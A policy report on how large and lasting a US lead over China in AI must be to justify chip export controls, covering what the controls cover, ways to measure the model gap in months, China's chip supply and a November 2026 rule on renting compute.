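# How large and durable an AI lead must be to justify compute denial

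## What compute denial is and what a lead is supposed to achieve

Compute denial is the attempt to stop a rival country from buying, making or renting the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Compute* means both the chips and the processing done on them. In practice, the United States is trying to deny compute to China, mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. American officials defend the controls as a way to preserve a *lead*, the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. The *frontier* consists of the most capable models in existence at a given date. Analysts disagree about how long a lead must be, and how long it must last, to outweigh the controls' drawbacks.

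### What AI chips do and who supplies them

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Developers set the parameters by training, in which they repeatedly run huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce them. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this a few steps at a time, whereas AI chips, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains, have thousands of cores that do the multiplications in parallel.

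A developer short of chips therefore has to train smaller models or train more slowly, test fewer ideas, and serve fewer users. The shortage also worsens with time. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, training compute has doubled roughly every six months since the deep-learning era began. A developer whose compute didn't grow for two years would have a sixteenth of the amount needed to keep up with that trend.

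Very few firms can supply these chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads in designing them, and one firm holds 86% of the market for accelerators (the general term for AI chips) in the figures that *Artificial Intelligence* collects. Nvidia does not manufacture its own designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes, and does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one working unit. Memory matters almost as much as the processor, because a fast processor is no use while it waits for data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which is fast enough to keep up. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

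Newcomers face high barriers at each of these steps. A government that can influence even one of the firms involved can affect most of the world's supply, which is why people think compute denial is feasible.

### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it uses performance thresholds to decide which products fall into two control categories, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The Bureau has had to change the test as companies designed around it. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the first limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models. In October 2023 the Bureau stopped relying on the speed at which chips exchange data with each other and adopted a measure of performance density,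 roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. The same revision extended the controls to weaker chips and more manufacturing tools, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

The controls on tools matter because a country that cannot buy chips may try to make them. They cover ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. American rules also apply to many goods that foreign factories produce with American technology, including chips made in Taiwan.

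"Forbid" is a slightly loose word here, because exporters can apply for a licence and the Bureau decides whether to refuse nearly every application or to weigh each one. By late 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to supply companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rules had left a gap for remote access, in which a Chinese company rents the use of chips in somebody else's data centre abroad. The Bureau had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such renting above a set scale.

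These controls do not completely cut off a rival's access to chips. They assume that somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Denial makes compute scarcer and more expensive for the rival, by an amount that analysts have to estimate.

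### From staying ahead to the largest possible lead

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American firms could sell China a wide range of semiconductor products and services before 2018, which earned them revenue and also helped China build some competitive capabilities. The policy followed a "sliding scale," under which firms could sell China older technology as American technology advanced, provided that the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead.

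Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that idea in a speech to a technology summit on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that the strategic environment had changed and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He said sanctions had forced Russia's army to put dishwasher chips into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could impose costs on adversaries as well as prevent the spread of technology.

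Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips. A gap of two chip generations does not translate directly into a set number of months between AI models, since the rival can use more of its weaker chips, or use them better. He also didn't say how large the lead should be. With a goal of "as large as possible", officials know to extend the lead but not when it would be big enough, or when another month would no longer be worth what it takes to gain it.

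Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls them a decisive shift because they directly targeted the compute behind frontier AI, whereas earlier restrictions had begun with individual firms. The Bureau tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in the November 2026 rule that restricted renting chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

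In between, the aim seemed to change. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Allowing its sale is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had dropped, though the administration did not present it that way. Congress was meanwhile discussing tighter limits on renting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals, which seems fair.

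### Four things a lead could be for

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay for the Washington research institute CSIS, Barath Harithas complains that American analysts agree on restricting China's access to chips but haven't defined success. He treats the controls as a means to leadership in AI, but leadership can serve several purposes, which may require leads of quite different lengths.

The most ordinary of these is economic strength. Sullivan called advances in computing "new sources of economic growth", and a company with the best model can charge for it until somebody else offers one as good. On this view each extra month of lead is worth something, and the lead earns more if early customers stay after the rival catches up. But having the best model does not guarantee customers. Jin and colleagues traced the spread of Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download,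 and found that developers and scientists in both countries were adopting them, although American patents hardly mention them. A country could be months ahead at the frontier while much of the world builds on its rival's cheaper models.

Military advantage is the purpose officials name most often. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". To serve this purpose, a lead must last longer than armed forces need to put a better model to use, which often takes years for weapons and new ways of fighting. A lead of a few months might end before it affected the balance of forces.

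Cyber operations are different because a model that finds software flaws is useful as soon as it works. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, run with their safeguards disabled, reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. A defender who gets the better model first can use the lead to find and fix weaknesses. The lead needed depends on how fast organisations patch their systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

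A lead in models also does not protect against a rival who uses the leader's own models. In 2025 a group that Anthropic, an American AI developer, attributed to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Such an order controls who may use a model, which denying chips cannot do.

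The purpose with the highest stakes is to be first through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that progress keeps accelerating. If AI does most of the research, the side that is ahead has better researchers and may extend its lead, which this report calls a compounding lead. A lead of a few months at the start might then grow into a decisive advantage, while a lead gained and lost before the start would not help. Harithas (CSIS) describes, but does not argue for, a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) will found a "hundred-year dynasty". If leads do not compound, the case for denial has to rest on the other purposes.

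Finally, a lead could give a developer time for safety work. A developer with a comfortable margin can slow down to test its systems and fix their faults without being overtaken. This deliberate slowing is called pacing, and it requires a lead at least as long as the slowdown. Pacing uses up the lead, so a government cannot plan to use the same six months both for caution and for winning a race through an intelligence explosion.

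One safety argument for export controls would hold even if the United States and China were level in AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends limiting exports of chipmaking equipment so that chip production stays concentrated. Inspectors could then track new chips more easily if governments ever agreed to limit AI development. This argument supports controls on chipmaking equipment more than controls on sales of finished chips.

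### The question to answer

When the Bureau published its rule on renting, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). People in this debate often infer the merit of the controls from the existence or value of the lead. But the United States might well be ahead without any controls, thanks to its companies, capital and researchers, so only the months that denial adds to the lead count in its favor.

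Call the lead that would exist without denial L, the months that denial adds D, and the cost of denial C. Let V(x) be the value of a lead of x months for some stated purpose. Denial is justified for that purpose if

V(L + D) − V(L) > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead would be five months without controls and eight with them, so D is three. Suppose also that the purpose has a sharp *required lead*, the smallest lead that achieves it. Denial achieves nothing if the required lead is twelve months, because eight is too few, or if it is four months, because five would have been enough. The three extra months matter only if the required lead is longer than five months and no longer than eight.

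That example is harsher than most real cases. For some purposes, such as economic strength, each added month of lead probably brings a little more value. Where there is a sharp threshold, nobody knows exactly where it lies. If the required lead were equally likely to be any whole number of months from one to twenty-four, each added month would raise the chance of reaching it by about 4 percentage points, and three added months would raise it by 12.5. The most sensible reading of "as large a lead as possible" is therefore that, under enough uncertainty, every month is worth something. That doesn't show that each month is worth what it takes to gain it.

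L is also impossible to observe, since nobody can see what would have happened if the United States had not restricted chip sales. D could be smaller than it looks, because rivals adapt. Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less compute. They claim only an association, but if the controls did cause part of the shift, more efficient methods made up for some of the compute that denial took away.

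The judgement then takes these steps:

1. Measure the present lead in months.
2. Estimate how many months the rival's shortage of compute adds to it.
3. Subtract what the rival recovers by copying, whether it trains on the leader's outputs, reads published research, hires staff or steals.
4. Estimate how long the remaining effect lasts and what the controls cost.
5. For each purpose, work out the required lead and the date by which the leader must have it, and ask whether a lead compounds.
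6. Compare the two: see whether the months that denial adds, at that date, achieve enough to justify the cost.

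## How to measure the lead in months

Measuring the American lead today gives L + D, the lead with the controls already in place. Even that is hard to measure, because developers release models weeks or months apart, the same model can lead on one test and trail on another, and no test is scored in months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, there was evidence both that it had closed the gap and that China would need until the following spring to match the best American model.

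### Looking back and looking forward

The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people who quote a gap usually mean the backward-looking one, since measuring it requires only past results. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research.

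OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, came out in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?* treats this as a clean measurement of the lead and distinguishes two ways to date it. In September 2024 it was the forward-looking gap, the time DeepSeek would take to catch up, though nobody could have known it yet. In January 2025 it was the backward-looking gap, the time since OpenAI had reached that level. On any given date, the two gaps are equal if the lead is steady, and the forward-looking gap is longer if the leader is pulling away.

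To turn a gap in scores into months, divide it by the speed at which scores rise. The usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, then finds the single score that best explains a model's results. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. If the follower is g points behind, the leader gains a points a year and the follower gains c, then

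backward-looking gap = 12 × g / a months,

forward-looking gap = 12 × g / c months.

A 7-point gap is a 6-month lead at the frontier's past rate of 14 points a year (12 × 7 / 14), or 5.6 months if the frontier gains 15 points a year. A follower that gains only 10 points a year needs 8.4 months to cover the same distance.

Converting a score gap to months works tolerably well in one real case. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in the data that Epoch AI published that May. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to pass that score, on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind by the calendar. The best American model when K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 6.1 points higher, which converts to 5.3 months.

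Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of frontier progress. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and cancels out when Epoch compares them, but differences of a month or two between published estimates still mean very little.

The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement. The backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one popular index just after its release and ninth by mid-September. It fell because four American companies had released better models.

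### What the main measurements found

The longest series is from Epoch AI. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was widest early on, when no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. In December 2025, the date of the newest models in the data, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

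In a more recent comparison, covering January to May 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. Epoch says this gap resembles the one between Chinese and American models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

Those two figures seem inconsistent, since 8 points at 14 a year is nearly seven months. They differ because Epoch uses a lenient test for whether one model has caught another. It recalculates the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch instead requires the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rises to six months. The six-month figure seems better for judging a lead, because a model with a 5% chance of being as good as its rival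 is probably worse.

Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, used different data. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Mozilla fitted trends to these figures and estimated a lag of three to six months. According to scaling01, task lengths have been doubling about every four months, so a follower that manages tasks half as long as the leader's is about four months behind. At that rate, a lag of three to six months would mean that the leader handles tasks 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's.

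Governments have run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks from five domains and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only the model's cyber skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* V4 Pro matched a five-month-old American model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On the 32-step simulated network attack described in the last section, it did worse than a seven-month-old American model that had not been at the cyber frontier.

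Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in that study, was four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated attack. The institute therefore gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated a lag of four to eight months for open models in general, drawing on outside data. The institute did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. The institute also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber skill that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

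That jump explains why Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by so much in the two governments' joint test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the hardest stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws and the American models on about 20.

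The institutes did not convert this into months, but their other results allow a rough bound. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which did about as well on the simulated attack as a model that Anthropic released in November 2025. K3's cyber gap in July 2026 was therefore probably less than eight months. The leader's current models could still be far more capable than K3, because this gap measures only the time since the leader was at the follower's level, not how far the leader has jumped since. Nobody knows how long Chinese developers will need to make the same jump.

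### One model, several leads

K3 shows how far the choice of test moves the answer. The day after its release, an article headed Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, in tests by Arena, a site where people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one. Other tests from the same days gave quite different results:

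| Test | Kimi K3 on release, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arena votes on web pages (Axios) | Ahead of the leading American models |
| Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, looking back |
| Epoch index, estimated score (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, looking back |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics (scaling01) | Below a seven-month-old American model |
| Epoch index, trend lines (scaling01) | 11 months behind, looking forward |

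The last figure is the time from Claude Mythos Preview's release in April 2026 to March 2027, when the Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's score. Counted from K3's release, it is under eight months. The forecast is uncertain because scaling01 estimated the index scores of both K3 and Mythos Preview, and the 90% band around the trend line runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's and Z.ai's individual trend lines both reach the same score in just under nine months.

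### Why the measurements disagree

A lead measured by which model people prefer may differ from one measured on hard tasks. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena at 2.7%, and The Korea Times cites the institute's report among those in which China appears to be erasing the American lead. Arena rates models from users' votes, roughly as chess federations rate players from games. The best models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and by the usual chess formula voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. A company choosing a chatbot can treat the two as close. But the gap is little guide to how they compare at mathematical research or breaking into networks, because most people's questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

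On a test with a maximum score, the gap between models also shrinks as they approach the top. CAISI's scale avoids this by measuring progress in the odds of solving a task, with every 200 points tripling the odds. Tripling the odds raises a model's success rate by 25 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about 6 if it starts at 90%. This is a good reason to distrust the gap reported in The Business Times. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg Intelligence report in which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Converting a percentage gap into months also requires knowing how fast scores on that test were rising.

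Developers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on, and considers it plausible that open-weight developers push harder on public benchmarks. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results with K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or multi-step computer tasks, and that none was a serious mathematics or cyber test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a more obscure skill, working out furniture assembly from photographs.

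Such differences don't always come from gaming. In OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of new Chinese models, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, while Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. With search and code tools, the scores were 63.9 and 63.6. The American model has stronger knowledge and reasoning without tools, but a customer who always supplies them might see no gap.

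A model's score can also change when an index is revised. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6 in one Epoch dataset and 146.5 in a later one, a difference equal to about a month and a half of frontier progress. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, weights its tests by hand, and multi-step tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its index. It later changed its method. In July, K3 was less than two months behind on that index, but in late November Ahmed reported scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the Chinese one. Part of that gap comes from American releases and part from the new method. The two scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

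Dating the lead from the first model to cross a score can introduce the opposite bias, making the lead look slightly too long. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a score is more likely than not to have had a lucky run. Closed developers usually have more models in the tests, so they have more chances to get lucky.

### Models held back before release

Almost every estimate above dates a model from its public release, but a developer may have been using it for months by then. Suppose American developers hold a finished model for h months before release and Chinese developers hold theirs for k months. Then

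lead by completion date = lead by release date + h − k.

Suppose American models come out seven months before comparable Chinese ones, and American developers hold finished models for three months before release while Chinese developers hold theirs for one. The real lead is then nine months. If American developers started holding models for five months, the lead by release date would shrink to five months, although neither side's capabilities had changed.

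There is some evidence about h. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April, though scaling01 cautions that this may have been an earlier version. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay from late 2026, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the lead, a figure that is the essayist's personal estimate. The direction of the correction is more certain than its size, and Epoch also lists unreleased models among the reasons its four-month figure may be too low.

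The release date is the right one for measuring a lead in economic strength, because a company selling access to a model earns nothing from it before release. The completion date is better for measuring a lead in AI research, because a developer benefits from the day its own staff can use the model.

### The lead in December 2026

The latest estimates of the lead agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Ahmed's article of 27 November gives Epoch's estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and ChinaTalk uses the same Epoch figure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the same kind of many-test comparison, in which China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months ago. The "up to nine months" in the headline of Ahmed's article is a projection, not a measurement.

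A reasonable estimate of the present lead on broad ability, looking back, is five to nine months, with seven as the best single guess. The lower end allows for K3, which came within about five months on the day of its release. The upper end adds ChinaTalk's two months for models held back to Epoch's six to seven. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro falls inside the range. The forward-looking gap is probably longer, perhaps nine to eleven months, but that figure rests mainly on one blogger's trend lines. The lead may be only zero to three months for chat and everyday coding, while for the hardest mathematics it was more than seven months in July.

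## How many months a compute advantage is worth

The measured lead of about seven months is L + D, where L is the lead American developers would have without denial and D is the months that denial adds. Separating the two requires converting a compute advantage into months. A short formula does this, but it depends on how much more compute the leader has and how fast the frontier is moving, and nobody knows either number well.

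### From a ratio to months

*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the processing has doubled its effective compute without buying a chip. Assume that equal effective compute produces equally good models. Let the leader have R times as much as the follower, and let the leader's effective compute grow by a factor g each year. Going back t years, the leader had less than today by a factor of g multiplied by itself t times. It was at the follower's present level when that factor equalled R, so

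lead in years = ln R / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If R equals g, the lead is exactly one year. For R = 16, growth of g = 5 gives 1.72 years, or about 21 months, and g = 15 gives 1.02 years, or about 12 months.

The two growth rates differ in whether they include improvements in algorithms. The six-month doubling of training compute amounts to a factor of four a year, so g = 5 is roughly the growth of compute alone. Using g = 15 multiplies that by three, a common estimate of how much algorithms improve each year. The higher rate is right only if both sides use the same algorithms at the same time. If the follower's algorithms are instead as old as its models, the follower today has the same algorithms the leader had 21 months ago. The improvement cancels out when the two are compared, and only the growth of compute counts. The 21-month answer therefore applies if the leader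 keeps its methods to itself, and the 12-month answer if every improvement spreads at once.

The real world is probably nearer the second case. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how cheaper chips and better algorithms let more developers afford a given level of performance while also letting the biggest investors go further. If both sides gain equally, the ratio between them stays the same. The factor of three is a rough estimate that depends on which models researchers include, because a wastefully trained model makes the next efficient one look like a bigger advance than it was.

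Faster progress makes a given compute ratio worth fewer months. Doubling the leader's advantage adds 5.2 months if effective compute grows fivefold a year and 3.1 months if it grows fifteenfold. If AI tools sped up research until effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, the 16-fold advantage would be worth only 7 months. The follower would still have a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute and be no closer in ability. The lead would be shorter only because the frontier would cover the same distance in less time. Anyone who counts only months could wrongly conclude that compute matters less as AI progress speeds up.

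The formula gives the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap uses the follower's growth rate in place of g. If the leader grows by a factor of 15 a year and the follower by a factor of 10, a follower 12 months behind needs 14 months to reach the leader's present level. Denial is worth somewhat more by the forward-looking measure because it can slow the follower's growth as well as raise R.

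### The sixteenfold estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the best-known estimate of this kind. According to ChinaTalk's essay on an American slowdown, IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. IFP infers from the historical relationship between compute and capability that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is only about half as long, so IFP also asks how much of the gap Chinese developers close through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

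In the formula, a 16-fold ratio gives 13 months when g is about 13. If compute grows fourfold a year, that value of g means algorithms improve by a factor of 3.2 a year, so the IFP figure fits the assumption that both sides share their algorithms. If they don't, the same ratio would imply a lead of well over a year and a half.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI risk, also cites a 16-fold ratio and 13 months, but it appears to draw on the same work rather than on a separate measurement. The formula is uncontroversial, and most of the doubt is about the 16-fold ratio.

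### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts count compute in *H100-equivalents*, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit ignores memory, which matters a great deal for running models. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it is better than an H100 at inference. The same study counted every route by which Chinese companies get chips and estimated that they had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models require, gave nearly the same total.

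| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Later estimates give rented compute a smaller share. IFP's breakdown, in Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, puts remote access at nearly a quarter of supply and smuggled chips at a fifth, which leaves about 55% for domestic chips and legal imports. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a new model to put remote access at about a fifth in November 2026, but in the same month ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put it at two-fifths. Because ChinaTalk's figures differ by a factor of two, the IFP shares are best treated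 as a middle estimate.

Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying the H200s that Washington had approved. 80,000 Hours reports that they instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards meant for gaming and design, which fall just under the export-control limits.

Smuggling is the hardest part to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first estimate starts by adding up alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, taken from indictments and press investigations, for a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of that total, and courts have tested few of the allegations. Epoch then adjusts for false claims and undetected smuggling, guessing that investigators detect about a quarter of all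 smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells.

The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security fall within that range, but they support it less than independent estimates would, because Epoch modelled its grey-market estimate on the Center's and ChinaTalk built on the Center's figure for 2024.

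Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, while IFP puts the share at a fifth. Most of the difference arises because Epoch's total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding those chips, which ChinaTalk puts at about a million H100-equivalents, lowers Epoch's share to about 23%.

Customs records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Enforcement also seems to have some effect. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% when Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, although some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

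### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau's rule on renting chips also covers smuggling and contract manufacturing. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The limit applies to every company with a Chinese ultimate parent and to middlemen who knowingly serve one. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers risks being treated as a violator. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences.

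To reduce smuggling, the Bureau now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. American-owned buyers are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. The third part ends a self-certification scheme that let factories make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

The rule also reverses the government's legal position. According to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority over the sale of computing power. He told the Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that everything would now depend on enforcement.

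Chinese companies could get round the rule in several ways. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could move its rented work from Malaysia to Virginia unless the Bureau closes that gap. Officials will decide applications case by case, without published criteria. The rule also exempts compute that a company uses only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos and products. One company, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the exemption could become a very large loophole if it is read broadly.

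The first reports nevertheless describe a real shortage. Tencent's president told analysts the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive expects its compute shortage to worsen over the next two years and says its in-house chips are already training the next Qwen models, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for a Singaporean company that supplies ByteDance. Ahmed notes a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed its releases. Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in Asia, which suggests that some Chinese customers had left.

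The effects vary by company. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and priority access to the best domestic ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have neither, and they need to keep releasing new models to raise money. Businesses that build products on existing models have hardly noticed. Mint also lists possible workarounds, such as renting compute through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, or bringing in H200s said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong.

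### What denial adds

If China loses a share s of its compute, R rises to R / (1 − s), and the lead grows by

−ln(1 − s) / ln g years.

The present ratio R cancels out, so these figures don't depend on whether it is really 16. At g = 15, losing the rented quarter of supply adds a little over one month, and losing the smuggled fifth as well brings the total to about two and a half months.

| China loses | Months added, g = 5 | Months added, g = 15 |
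|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips (20%) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Remote access (25%) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Both (45%) | 4.5 | 2.6 |

Companies elsewhere, most of them American, buy the chips that China cannot, but this hardly changes the result. If the leader has 16 units of compute, gaining the quarter-unit that China loses adds about two more days to the lead.

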